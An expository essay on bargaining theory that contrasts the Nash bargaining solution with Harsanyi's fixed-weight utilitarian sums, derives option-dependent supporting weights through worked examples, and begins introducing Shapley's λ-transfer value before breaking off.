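# Bargaining Solutions and Weighted Utilitarian Sums: When the Weights Depend on the Options

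## Utilities, feasible sets and Harsanyi's theorem

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for several parties who want different things, based on the outcomes they could reach by agreement and what each of them gets if they fail to agree. Another way to pick is to choose the outcome with the largest weighted utilitarian sum, which multiplies each party's utility by a weight and adds the results. Nash (1950) founded the modern theory of bargaining solutions in *The Bargaining Problem*, and Harsanyi (1955) gave the best-known modern argument for weighted utilitarian sums in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The parties may be people, firms or states, or they may be parts of a single decision-maker, such as the rival moral theories that one person partly believes. A composite agent chooses on behalf of several such parties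 or parts.

### Utility over lotteries

Both papers measure preferences with a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. It uses choices between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates the method with fruit. If someone likes bananas best, coconuts least and strawberries in between, a banana gets utility 1 and a coconut gets 0. The utility of a strawberry is the probability *s* at which this person is indifferent between a strawberry for sure and a gamble that gives a banana with probability *s* and a coconut otherwise. If they are indifferent when the chance of a banana is 60%, the strawberry's utility is 0.6. The utility of a lottery over several fruits is its expected utility, which is the sum of each fruit's utility times its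 probability.

Bananas and coconuts were just convenient endpoints. Someone who measured the same preferences between grapes and lemons would get different numbers, and each new number would equal *a* times the old one plus *b*, with *a* positive. The zero and the unit of a utility scale are therefore arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. This change preserves ratios between differences on one person's scale, but Ann's 0.6 and Bob's 0.3 don't show that Ann likes strawberries more than Bob does. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that one could also cube all the numbers and still rank every lottery correctly, losing only the expected-utility formula. The formula picks out a convenient scale for attitudes to risk, but we need a further argument to show that this scale also measures how strongly somebody wants something.

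Such a scale exists whenever a person's preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires the person to be able to compare any two lotteries, and transitivity requires the comparisons to line up without cycles. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability, however small, could offset them. The fourth is the independence axiom: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the person prefers. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, writes it formally. For any lotteries μ, ν and λ, and any probability *p* above 0 and up to 1,

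μ ⪯ ν if and only if *p*μ + (1 − *p*)λ ⪯ *p*ν + (1 − *p*)λ,

where ⪯ means "is no better than".

Suppose Ann's utilities are 1 for a banana, 0.6 for a strawberry, 0.4 for an apple and 0 for a coconut. She chooses between a strawberry and an apple, but gets the fruit she chose only with probability 1/4. With probability 3/4 she gets a coconut whatever she chose. The strawberry lottery is worth 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 and the apple lottery 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. If a banana replaces the coconut, the lotteries are worth 0.90 and 0.85. The gap is still 0.05 because the third fruit adds the same amount to both lotteries. This makes sense for one person, because if the third fruit comes up, her choice made no difference, so she may as well choose as if it won't. It is much less obvious that a group should reason this way, since a group may care about giving everybody a fair chance.

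### The feasible set and its supporting weights

Now suppose Ann and Bob inherit a house together. If they cannot agree what to do with it, the courts will tie it up for years, and both assign that outcome a utility of 0. They have three possible agreements. Ann can live in the house, which gives her 10 and Bob 0. Bob can live in it, which gives him 10 and Ann 0. They can also rent it out, which gives Ann 6 and Bob 8.

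On a graph with Ann's utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis, the agreements are at (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 8). The disagreement point, which gives the parties' utilities if they reach no agreement, is at (0, 0), and a party's gain is its utility minus its utility there. Ann and Bob can also choose between options by lottery. If they toss a coin between letting Ann live there and renting, their expected utilities are (8, 4), halfway between the points for those two options. By varying the probabilities, they can reach every point on the line between any two points they can reach, which means that the set of points they can reach is convex. This is the feasible set, which consists of all the utility pairs that the options and the lotteries over them can produce. Here it is a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0), (6, 8) and (0, 10).

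A feasible point lies on the Pareto frontier if no other feasible point gives one party more without giving another less. For the house, the frontier is the bent line from (0, 10) through (6, 8) to (10, 0).

Next, choose a weight for each party and score every point by the weighted sum

*w*(Ann) × *u*(Ann) + *w*(Bob) × *u*(Bob).

Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the ratio of the weights. Moving the line up and to the right without changing its slope raises the sum, so the last feasible point it touches has the highest weighted sum. With equal weights that point is (6, 8), which scores 14, compared with 10 at either end of the frontier. If Ann's utility counts three times as much as Bob's, the line is steeper and the last point is (10, 0), which scores 30, compared with 26 for renting at (6, 8).

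We can also start from a point on the frontier and find weights for which it has the highest sum. A convex set has no dents, so we can always draw a straight line through a frontier point with the entire set on one side. The slope of this line gives the weights, which are called the point's supporting weights. At a corner, a range of slopes works. For example, renting maximizes the weighted sum for every ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's from 1/3 to 2. On a smoothly curved stretch, only one slope works. At the end of a curved frontier, the line may have to be horizontal or vertical, which means one person's weight is zero.

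This result can fail if the feasible set is not convex. Suppose that renting gave only (4, 4) and that Ann and Bob refused to use lotteries. Neither of the other two agreements would make one of them better off without hurting the other, so (4, 4) would be on the frontier of the three options. But no weights would select it. Its score, 4*w*(Ann) + 4*w*(Bob), would have to be at least 10*w*(Ann) and at least 10*w*(Bob). Adding these requirements implies that 8 times the total weight is at least 10 times the total weight, which is impossible. If Ann and Bob allow a coin toss over who gets the house, they can have (5, 5), and (4, 4) is no longer on the frontier.

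With a convex set, then, it is no achievement to maximize *some* weighted sum. Any rule that always lands on the frontier does it.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem is about a group, or an observer who judges on the group's behalf, with a ranking of all lotteries over some set of outcomes. It has three premises:

1. Each individual's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms.
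2. The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
3. The group respects unanimity: if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

Let *U*₁, …, *U*ₙ be utility functions for the individuals and *W* a utility function for the group. Then there are constants *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and *b* such that, for every lottery *p*,

*W*(*p*) = *a*₁*U*₁(*p*) + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ(*p*) + *b*.

The third premise is the version that Harsanyi used in 1955, although Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that he already suggested a stronger one in a footnote. One reason to strengthen it is that the weak version permits negative weights. A malicious group that wants all of its members to be as badly off as possible still satisfies it, because the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. Pivato describes the effects of two stronger versions in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation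 Theorem*. If the group ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does, no weight is negative. If it also strictly prefers the first lottery when at least one member does and none prefers the second, every weight is positive. The weights are unique, apart from a common multiplier, if for each member there is a pair of lotteries between which only that member has a preference. Without that condition, the weights may not be unique. For example, when two members have identical utilities, only the total of their two weights matters.

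The fixed-weight sum uses the same constants for every lottery *p*, which is its most important feature for the comparison with bargaining. The group therefore has one ranking, and it chooses the highest-ranked lottery from any feasible set. The lines along which the weighted sum is constant have the same slope whatever the feasible set.

The weights in Harsanyi's theorem stay fixed as the options change, but Harsanyi took one list of utility functions as given. The economist Amartya Sen objected that a different list could have different weights. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answered this objection by proving a version of the theorem for rules that cover every possible list. He kept unanimity and the expected-utility axioms and added a condition from Kenneth Arrow's theory of voting, that the group's ranking of two lotteries depends only on the individuals' utilities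 for those two. If there is at least a modest variety of outcomes, the same weights then apply to every list. In bargaining theory, the weights shift even when the utility functions stay the same, so the shift does not depend on Sen's point.

The theorem's premises don't determine how large the weights are or whether Ann should count as much as Bob. Mongin points out that equal weights require a separate symmetry condition. The sizes of the weights also depend on the units of utility. If Ann restates her utilities in units half as large, all her numbers double, and her weight has to halve for the group's ranking to stay the same. Mongin and Pivato observe that one can trivially pick scales on which every weight equals 1, but that no premise of the theorem justifies this choice. Calling the weights "equal" is therefore meaningless without a way of comparing Ann's unit with Bob's.

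There is a long dispute about whether any of this amounts to utilitarianism. Sen and John Weymark held that a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities need not be a sum of well-being. Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, arguing that the older utilitarians' talk of well-being was too indeterminate to pick out a different quantity that he could have missed. The dispute matters for ethics but does not affect whether the formula holds.

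The theorem also assumes, less visibly, that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato show that it fails if people have their own subjective probabilities, as they do when they bet on horses. Two people with different tastes who rank at least one pair of prospects alike cannot satisfy the corresponding premises, with the strong form of unanimity, unless their probabilities are identical.

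Harsanyi had a society and its members in mind. Hänni lists wider uses: the European Union deciding for its member states, a person deciding for their future selves or between moral theories, and an AI agent acting for a group of humans. He warns that it is not always clear whether or how the theorem applies to such cases. Some wholes might reasonably care about things that none of their parts care about, which would violate the unanimity premise.

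### Nash's bargaining problem

Nash asked how much two rational people should each expect to gain from a chance to bargain. He idealized them heavily, assuming that each fully knows the other's tastes and that they are equally good at bargaining. He also assumed that each obeys the expected-utility axioms, including independence, but he did not assume that the pair has preferences as a group, and he imposed none of these axioms on it.

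A bargaining problem in Nash's sense consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The set is convex, for the reason given above, and compact, meaning it is bounded and includes its edge. Modern accounts usually list four axioms for the solution. Nash numbered only three of them as conditions on the solution; he built the third one below into his treatment of utility.

- **Efficiency.** The parties do not settle on a point if another feasible point is better for both.
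- **Symmetry.** If the problem looks the same after the two parties swap places, they gain equally.
- **Scale invariance.** Changing the unit of one party's utility changes the numbers of the solution accordingly and nothing else.
- **Choice consistency.** If some options disappear but the point that the parties would have chosen is still there, they still choose it.

Most of the literature calls the last condition, choice consistency, "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which is also the usual name for Arrow's condition in Mongin's proof. The two conditions are different. Choice consistency concerns removing options, so it also differs from the independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries.

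Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. It picks the feasible point that maximizes the product of the gains,

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the utilities at the disagreement point and neither party ends up below its own. This is the Nash solution. (A weighted form, for parties with unequal bargaining power, raises each gain to a power first.) For the inherited house it selects renting, with a product of 6 × 8 = 48.

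In the proof, we put the disagreement point at zero and choose units so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1). The feasible set must then lie on or below the line *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 2, because Ann and Bob could mix any feasible point above the line with (1, 1) and get a product greater than 1. Next, we draw a large square that is symmetric between the two parties, has one side along that line and contains the feasible set. If the square were the feasible set, efficiency and symmetry would force the choice of (1, 1). By choice consistency, (1, 1) is also the choice from the smaller, real set. The line is the ruler again, with equal weights on the rescaled utilities.

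Nash illustrated the rule with two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap goods but have no money. He assumed that each person values a bundle at the sum of their values for the goods in it.

| Good | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack | Holder after Nash's bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 | Jack |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 | Jack |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 | Jack |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 | Jack |
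| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 | Bill |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 | Bill |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 | Bill |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 | Bill |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 | Jack |

Bill receives goods worth 20 to him and gives up goods worth 8, so he gains 12. Jack gains 9 − 4 = 5, and the product is 60. The ball goes to Jack although Bill's utility for it is twice as high. Maximizing the sum of the utilities as they stand, with equal weights, would leave the ball with Bill, for gains of 14 and 4. This would raise the total from 17 to 18 but lower the product to 56.

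Nash's bargain still maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, as any point on the frontier of a convex set must. It does so when Jack's utility counts two to three times as much as Bill's. This does not mean that Jack matters more, since Nash stressed that the units in the table are arbitrary, and a different unit for Jack would make the weights equal. Someone who saw only this one swap could not tell whether Bill and Jack had used Nash's solution or maximized a sum with suitable fixed weights.

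## Reading the weights off a Nash bargain

Under Nash's rule, Ann and Bob rent out the house they inherited, and she gains 6 while he gains 8. This bargain maximizes a weighted sum in which Ann's weight is 1/6 and Bob's is 1/8. With those weights, renting scores 6/6 + 8/8 = 2, while letting Ann live there scores about 1.67 and letting Bob live there scores 1.25. In every Nash bargain, each party's weight in this sum is 1 divided by its gain. The weights therefore depend on which options are feasible, because the gains do.

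### Where the formula comes from

Let *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ be the parties' gains at any feasible point, and let *G*₁, …, *G*ₙ be their gains at the Nash solution. Let *a*ᵢ be party *i*'s exponent in the weighted form of the solution, so that every *a*ᵢ is 1 in the ordinary form. A point with the largest product also has the largest logarithm of the product, so we can maximize

*a*₁ log *g*₁ + … + *a*ₙ log *g*ₙ

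instead, as Vazirani (2009), in *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*, does to compute solutions.

Now suppose the parties are at the Nash solution and consider moving towards some other feasible point. The feasible set is convex, so they can go a small fraction of the way. The slope of log *g* is 1/*g*, which means that the sum of logarithms starts to change at the rate

*a*₁(*g*₁ − *G*₁)/*G*₁ + … + *a*ₙ(*g*ₙ − *G*ₙ)/*G*ₙ.

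This rate cannot be positive. If it were, a small step would increase the product, and the parties would not have been at the Nash solution. Rearranging gives

(*a*₁/*G*₁)*g*₁ + … + (*a*ₙ/*G*ₙ)*g*ₙ ≤ *a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ.

The left-hand side is a weighted sum of the gains at the other point, with weights *a*ᵢ/*G*ᵢ. The right-hand side is the same weighted sum at the Nash solution, because each *G*ᵢ cancels. No feasible point scores higher than the Nash solution, so *a*ᵢ/*G*ᵢ are supporting weights. When all parties have equal power, the weights are 1/*G*ᵢ. The argument works even if the frontier has corners, but it needs at least one feasible point where every party gains something, since otherwise some *G*ᵢ could be zero and its weight undefined.

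For two parties with equal power, the inequality means that no alternative to the Nash solution raises one party's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. For example, if Ann moves into the house instead of renting it out, her gain rises by 67% and Bob's falls by 100%. Rachmilevitch (2023), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution*, gives the corresponding condition for two people dividing a pie. At the Nash division, a slightly bigger slice would raise each person's utility by the same percentage.

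In Nash's own example, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the weights are 1/12 and 1/5. Jack's utility counts 2.4 times as much as Bill's, and their swap maximizes the weighted sum whenever that ratio is between two and three.

### Equal weighted gains

With equal bargaining power, each person's gain multiplied by their weight equals 1. The Nash solution therefore makes everyone's weighted gain equal, and it also maximizes the sum of those weighted gains. Conversely, any point that does both under the same weights is the Nash solution.

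To prove it, suppose that a point with positive gains *G*₁, …, *G*ₙ maximizes the sum with positive weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, and that every weighted gain *w*ᵢ*G*ᵢ equals the same number *c*. We need one standard fact, the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. The geometric mean of *n* non-negative numbers is the *n*th root of their product, and it is never larger than their ordinary average. The two are equal only if all the numbers are the same. For any other feasible point where no party ends up below its disagreement utility,

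geometric mean of the *w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ ≤ average of the *w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ ≤ average of the *w*ᵢ*G*ᵢ = *c*.

The second step holds because our point maximizes the weighted sum. Since the weighted gains at our point all equal *c*, their geometric mean is also *c*, so no other point has a larger product of weighted gains. Each of these products contains the same factor, *w*₁ × … × *w*ₙ, and dividing by it shows that no other point has a larger product of plain gains either. A tie would require both inequalities to be equalities, so every weighted gain at the other point would equal *c*, which makes it the same point.

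In *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights, and Implementation of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, Matveenko (2011) traces the link between Nash's rule and these two aims to Lloyd Shapley, who used it in 1969 to define a solution for a much wider class of games. Matveenko also proves a version for unequal bargaining power, in which the weights that equalize the gains differ from the weights in the sum that the solution maximizes. Suppose Ann has twice Bob's power in the dispute over the house. The weighted Nash solution is then a lottery with a 5/6 chance of renting and a 1/6 chance that Ann lives there, and each of them gains 20/3. Because the gains are the same, the equalizing weights are equal. To get the weights for the sum, we multiply each equalizing weight by the party's power, so Ann's weight is twice Bob's.

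In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, Garrabrant (2022) treats the theorem as a way to avoid comparing people's units in advance. To maximize a sum of utilities, we need to know how much each person counts and how their units compare. To equalize gains, we need to know where each person's zero is and how their units compare. If we know how much each person counts and where their zero is, we can choose the units so that the same outcome achieves both aims.

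With three or more parties, requiring equal weighted gains is stricter than requiring the smallest weighted gain to be as large as possible. Suppose Ann and Bob divide a cake worth 1 to each of them, while Carol gets a separate gift worth 1 to her. Ann and Bob each have a weight of 1, and Carol has a weight of 0.1. If Ann takes 80% of the cake, the weighted gains are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The weighted sum is as large as possible, and so is the smallest weighted gain, since Carol has everything she can get. But the Nash solution splits the cake evenly.

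For two parties, Rachmilevitch describes the Nash outcome as lying between the outcome with the largest unweighted sum of gains and the one with equal unweighted gains. With three parties, it may not lie between them. Suppose only one of Ann, Bob and Carol can have a prize, which is worth 6 to Ann, 3 to Bob and 1 to Carol, and they can use a lottery. Maximizing the unweighted sum gives Ann the prize for sure, so Bob gains nothing. Equalizing gains gives each person an expected gain of 2/3. The Nash solution gives each a one-third chance of the prize, so Bob's expected gain is 1, more than under either alternative.

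The theorem also suggests a way to search for the Nash solution. The search starts anywhere on the frontier, finds the supporting weights there, moves to the frontier point where the gains are equal under those weights, and repeats. Matveenko asks whether a society that adjusted its weights this way would reach the Nash solution. It may not. Suppose the frontier is a quarter of a circle with radius 1 and the society starts at (0.8, 0.6). The supporting weights are 4:3, and the gains are equal under those weights at (0.6, 0.8). The supporting weights there are 3:4, which send the society back to (0.8, 0.6). It alternates between these two points and never reaches the Nash solution at about (0.71, 0.71). For frontiers of the form δ*x*^*p* + (1 − δ)*y*^*p* = *C*, Matveenko finds that the process converges if *p* is between 1 and 2, which excludes the circle, where *p* = 2.

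### A cake and a pizza

Suppose Ann and Bob share a cake on Monday and a pizza on Tuesday. Each person's utility is proportional to the share they get, and if they can't agree, nobody gets anything. The whole cake is worth 1 to Ann and 1 to Bob, so Monday's feasible set, F₁, contains the non-negative utility pairs with

*u*₁ + *u*₂ ≤ 1.

The whole pizza is worth 2 to Ann and 1 to Bob. Tuesday's set, F₂, contains the non-negative pairs with

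*u*₁ + 2*u*₂ ≤ 2.

Nash's rule gives each of them half of the cake and half of the pizza. If Ann's share is *s*, the product of the gains is *s*(1 − *s*) on Monday and 2*s*(1 − *s*) on Tuesday, and both are largest at *s* = 1/2. The gains are then (1/2, 1/2) on Monday and (1, 1/2) on Tuesday. Each person's weight is 1 over their gain, so the weights are 2 and 2 on Monday, a ratio of 1:1, and 1 and 2 on Tuesday.

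No single pair of weights makes the even split maximize the weighted sum on both days. On Monday, moving cake from Bob to Ann raises her utility by as much as it lowers his. If the weights were unequal, moving cake to the person with the higher weight would increase the sum, so the even split maximizes it only if the weights are equal. On Tuesday, the same transfer raises Ann's utility by twice what Bob loses, so the even split maximizes the sum only if Bob's weight is twice Ann's. Both conditions hold only if both weights are zero.

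| Rule | Cake (F₁) | Pizza (F₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1/2) |
| Fixed weights 1:1 | any division | (2, 0) |
| Fixed weights 1:2 | (0, 1) | any division |

Ann has more at stake in F₂ than in F₁. She used the same scale on both days, and she is indifferent between a whole cake for certain and a 50% chance of a whole pizza, so the pizza is worth twice as much to her. A group that uses a fixed-weight sum takes this into account when it compares Monday with Tuesday. But F₂ is also exactly what F₁ would look like if Ann had restated her utilities in units half as large, in which case a group with a fixed-weight sum would also have to halve her weight. Nash's rule considers each set separately and is scale invariant, so it treats a real increase in Ann's stakes the same way as a change in her units.

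How much the weights move also depends on the disagreement point. Suppose that failing to agree about the pizza would end Ann and Bob's friendship, and that each would lose *k* as a result. Their gains from agreeing are now *u*₁ + *k* and *u*₂ + *k*. For *k* = 1, the Nash solution is (1.5, 0.25), and once *k* reaches 2 it is (2, 0), the same outcome as with fixed weights of 1:1. *On the relation between Nash bargaining solution and the weighting method* (2003) gives a general result: if the feasible set stays the same while the disagreement point gets worse and worse, with losses in fixed proportions *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ, the Nash solution approaches an outcome that maximizes the sum with weights 1/*r*₁, …, 1/*r*ₙ. This is because the weights are 1/gain, and when the losses from disagreement are huge, they make up almost all of each party's gain, so the options being bargained over hardly affect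 the ratio of the weights. We should therefore expect fairly stable weights when each decision is small compared with what the parties would lose by falling out.

### Nearly equal weights and distant outcomes

With the cake and the pizza, one weight was double the other. But a tiny difference in weights can also go with a large difference in outcomes. Take the convex set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, ε) and (0, 1), where ε is a small positive number. Its upper boundary is the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, ε), along which (1 − ε)*u*₁ + *u*₂ = 1.

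With equal weights, the sum is largest at (1, ε), where Ann gets all she could hope for and Bob gets almost nothing. The Nash solution is at

*u*₁ = 1/(2(1 − ε)), *u*₂ = 1/2,

which is close to an even split. Its supporting weights are in the ratio (1 − ε):1. If ε is 0.01, the Nash solution is (0.505, 0.5), with weights of 0.99:1. Raising Ann's weight by about 1%, to make the weights equal, moves the maximum of the sum all the way to (1, 0.01). Lowering it slightly, to 0.98, moves the maximum to (0, 1), where Bob gets everything.

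Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, uses this example to measure how far apart bargaining rules can be. He puts the disagreement point at (0, 0) and rescales both utilities so that each party's best feasible outcome is worth 1. The distance between two rules is the largest gap between their chosen points over all convex feasible sets, or the limit if no single set reaches it. The distance between Nash's rule and the unweighted sum is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which the example approaches as ε shrinks to zero.

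For comparison, the distance between Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is only about 0.37. That solution gives both parties the same fraction of the most that each could get. The two differ most on the set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1/2, 1) and (0, 1), where the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution selects (2/3, 2/3) and Nash's rule selects (1/2, 1).

Steinerberger connects the unweighted sum's behaviour with the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being who gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would have to give it everything. He calls the monster here a very slight one. Ann gains only about 1.01 units for every unit that Bob gives up.

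The distance between the two outcomes also doesn't measure how much worse each one is by the other rule's standard. With ε = 0.01, the unweighted sum is 1.01 at (1, 0.01) and about 1.005 at the Nash solution, a difference of half a percent. The product of the gains, however, is about 0.25 at the Nash solution and only 0.01 at (1, 0.01), so (1, 0.01) is far worse by Nash's standard. A group that mildly prefers the larger sum could choose the Nash solution here and give up very little.

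### Flat stretches and kinks

The outcome jumps in this example because the frontier has a long straight edge. All the points inside a straight edge have the same supporting weights, so the weights do not determine which of them the parties choose. Equal weights fit every division of the cake, including one that gives Ann 80%.

Supporting weights also differ from bargaining power. If Ann has four times Bob's power, the weighted Nash solution gives her 80% of the cake. The formula *a*ᵢ/*G*ᵢ then gives Ann a weight of 4/0.8 = 5 and Bob a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so the weights are still equal. On the quarter circle, the same difference in power gives weights of 2:1. How much a change in power changes the weights depends on how sharply the frontier curves.

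At a kink, where two edges meet, a range of weights fits one point. For renting out the house, the 1/gain formula gives a ratio of 4/3, but any ratio from 1/3 to 2 fits, so a group with a fixed ratio of 1 would also rent. To rule out fixed weights, an observer needs choices from at least two sets whose ranges don't overlap. The cake and the pizza meet this condition because only one ratio fits the even split in each, and the two ratios differ.

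Vazirani uses both cases in an algorithm for two-player problems with linear constraints. The frontier then consists of straight edges, and the solution is either on an edge, which has one weight ratio, or at a kink between two edges, which has a range of ratios. His algorithm narrows down the ratio by binary search, and each step only requires maximizing linear functions, which standard software can do. The theorem about equal weighted gains shows which way to adjust a guess. If Ann's weighted gain is larger than Bob's everywhere on the edge or kink that maximizes the current weighted sum, Bob's weight is too low, and if Bob's is larger everywhere, it is too high.

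### Turning weights into exponents

Sum weights cannot single out a point inside a straight edge, but the exponents of a weighted product can. Choose any frontier point where everyone gains, call the gains there *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, and let *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ be positive supporting weights. Now give each party the exponent

*e*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / (*w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ).

Each party's exponent is proportional to its supporting weight times its gain, and the exponents add up to 1. The chosen point is then the only feasible point that maximizes the product of the gains, each raised to its own exponent.

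The proof uses the fact that the natural logarithm of *x* is at most *x* − 1, with equality only when *x* is 1. Compare the logarithm of the weighted product at another feasible point with its value at the chosen point. The difference is

*e*₁ log(*g*₁/*p*₁) + … + *e*ₙ log(*g*ₙ/*p*ₙ) ≤ *e*₁(*g*₁/*p*₁ − 1) + … + *e*ₙ(*g*ₙ/*p*ₙ − 1).

Substituting the formula for the exponents turns the right-hand side into the weighted sum at the other point, divided by the weighted sum at the chosen point, minus 1. This cannot be positive, because the chosen point has the highest weighted sum. If the other point differs from the chosen one, some *g*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ is not 1, so the first inequality is strict and the other point has a smaller product.

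For the 80:20 division of the cake, the sum weights are equal and the exponents are 0.8 and 0.2. For an 80:20 division of the pizza, Ann's utility is 1.6, Bob's is 0.2, and the sum weights are 1:2. Multiplying each weight by the party's utility gives 1.6 and 0.4, so the exponents are again 0.8 and 0.2. Conversely, dividing each exponent by the party's gain gives the ratio of the sum weights, which is the weighted form of the 1/gain formula.

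As long as every exponent is positive, small changes to the exponents change the outcome only slightly. In the example with ε = 0.01, Ann's utility is her exponent divided by 0.99, until she reaches the corner at (1, 0.01). If her exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.6, her utility rises from about 0.51 to 0.61 and Bob's falls from 0.5 to 0.4. At a kink, the outcome may not change at all. For example, renting the house is the solution whenever Ann's exponent is between 0.2 and 0.6.

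Continuity can fail when some exponents are zero. In the earlier case, Ann and Bob divide a cake and Carol has her own gift. If either Ann or Bob has twice the other's exponent, that person gets two-thirds of the cake, however small both exponents are. When both exponents are zero, no division of the cake is close to the outcomes for all nearby exponents. A group that wants its choices to vary smoothly should therefore give everybody at least a small positive exponent.

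### Do the weights explain anything?

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out that we can find supporting weights for every point on the Pareto frontier. One could object that finding them for the Nash solution is therefore pointless. Suppose Ann and Bob had a silly rule that Ann eats everything on Mondays and Bob eats everything on Tuesdays. Neither outcome wastes anything, so each maximizes some weighted sum. The weights favour Ann on Monday and Bob on Tuesday, but nobody would say that they explain the rule.

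The objection holds for weights that we compute after seeing the outcome. If Ann and Bob can have new weights every day, no efficient choice could count as evidence against the claim that they maximize a weighted sum. But an efficient choice can violate weights that they fix in advance. If they commit to equal weights on Monday, Ann must get the whole pizza on Tuesday, and if they split it evenly, they have broken their commitment.

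In *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, Diffractor presents Harsanyi's theorem as showing that a weighted sum is "the only sane way" to aggregate utility functions, then introduces the result about frontier points as closely related. The two are related, but the order of the quantifiers is different. Harsanyi concludes that the same weights work for every feasible set, whereas under the frontier result each feasible set has some weights that work, and these may differ between sets. Only Harsanyi's conclusion restricts what a group can do when it faces one set after another.

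The 1/gain formula has some content, because it is false of most frontier points. If Ann gets 80% of the cake, the supporting weights are 1:1, but the reciprocals of the gains are in the ratio 1:4. These match only at the Nash solution. Still, we can't write down the weights until we know the gains, so the weights are a by-product of the bargain. If Ann and Bob follow Nash's rule, the equal exponents they always use explain their choices.

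The same objection applies to exponents, since every frontier point where everyone gains maximizes some weighted product. The claim that Ann and Bob maximize a weighted product rules out almost nothing unless the exponents must stay the same when the options change. Nash's rule keeps the exponents fixed and lets the sum weights vary, while a fixed-weight sum does the reverse.

Matveenko proposes that the parties first use their bargaining power to determine a menu of acceptable weights, rather than a single set. When a particular bargain comes up, an arbitrator chooses an outcome and weights from the menu to make the smallest weighted gain as large as possible. For two parties with equal power, the menu could contain every pair of weights whose product is 1. The best pair for any given outcome makes the two weighted gains equal, and each is then the square root of the product of the plain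 gains. The arbitrator therefore chooses the outcome with the largest product of gains, which is the Nash solution. The weights used depend on the feasible set, even though the menu is always the same.

A group that wants fixed weights needs a way to choose them, and *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* notes that Harsanyi's theorem leaves this open. Taking them from one Nash bargain and keeping them doesn't preserve the compromise. The weights from the cake bargain would give Ann the entire pizza, and the weights from the pizza bargain would give Bob the entire cake.

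Using the same weights everywhere still has an advantage. The paper considers players who make separate decisions and whose utilities add up across those decisions. If they maximize differently weighted sums, each can give up a little where the other values it more, and both can end up better off. For the same reason, weights that differ between F₁ and F₂ can leave Ann and Bob worse off when they face a lottery over the two.

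## Shapley's λ-transfer value

The Nash solution is the only outcome that both maximizes a weighted sum of the parties' gains and makes their weighted gains equal. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, generalized these two conditions to any number of players. An outcome is acceptable only if a single rescaling of the players' utilities makes it both efficient, meaning that it has the largest possible total, and equitable, meaning that it shares that total fairly. The paper appeared in print in 1969, and game theorists now call Shapley's solution the λ-transfer value.

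Shapley works out from a bargain which comparison of Ann's utility with Bob's it implies, rather than assuming a comparison in advance. In the opening of *Utility comparison and the theory of games* (reprinted in 1988), he grants that most theorists think such comparisons are a poor foundation for a theory, but argues that they still belong in it as a derived notion.

A fair share means an equal gain when there are two players, but its meaning is less clear when there are three. If Ann can do well with either Bob or Carol, while Bob and Carol can do nothing without her, an equal split doesn't reflect how much more the group depends on Ann. Shapley therefore needed a measure of what each player contributes, and he had introduced one in 1953.

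### The Shapley value

The Shapley value applies when the players can pay each other in something like money. A coalition is any group of players, and its worth is the total that its members can secure by themselves. Suppose the players join a coalition one at a time in a random order, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises its worth. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders.

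Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, uses gloves as an example. Suppose Ann has a left glove, and Bob and Carol have a right glove each. A pair sells for $1 and a single glove is worthless. A player's Shapley value is the average amount they add when the three arrive in random order. Ann completes a pair unless she arrives first, so her value is 2/3. Bob completes a pair only if Ann arrives first and he arrives second. That is one of the six possible orders, so his value is 1/6, as is Carol's. In a competitive market, Bob and Carol would get nothing, because the spare right glove would push the price of right gloves down to zero.

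Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, explains that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It divides the whole worth of the full group, treats interchangeable players alike, and gives nothing to a player who never adds anything. It is also additive, meaning that a player's value in two games together is the sum of the player's values in each.

### Finding the weights

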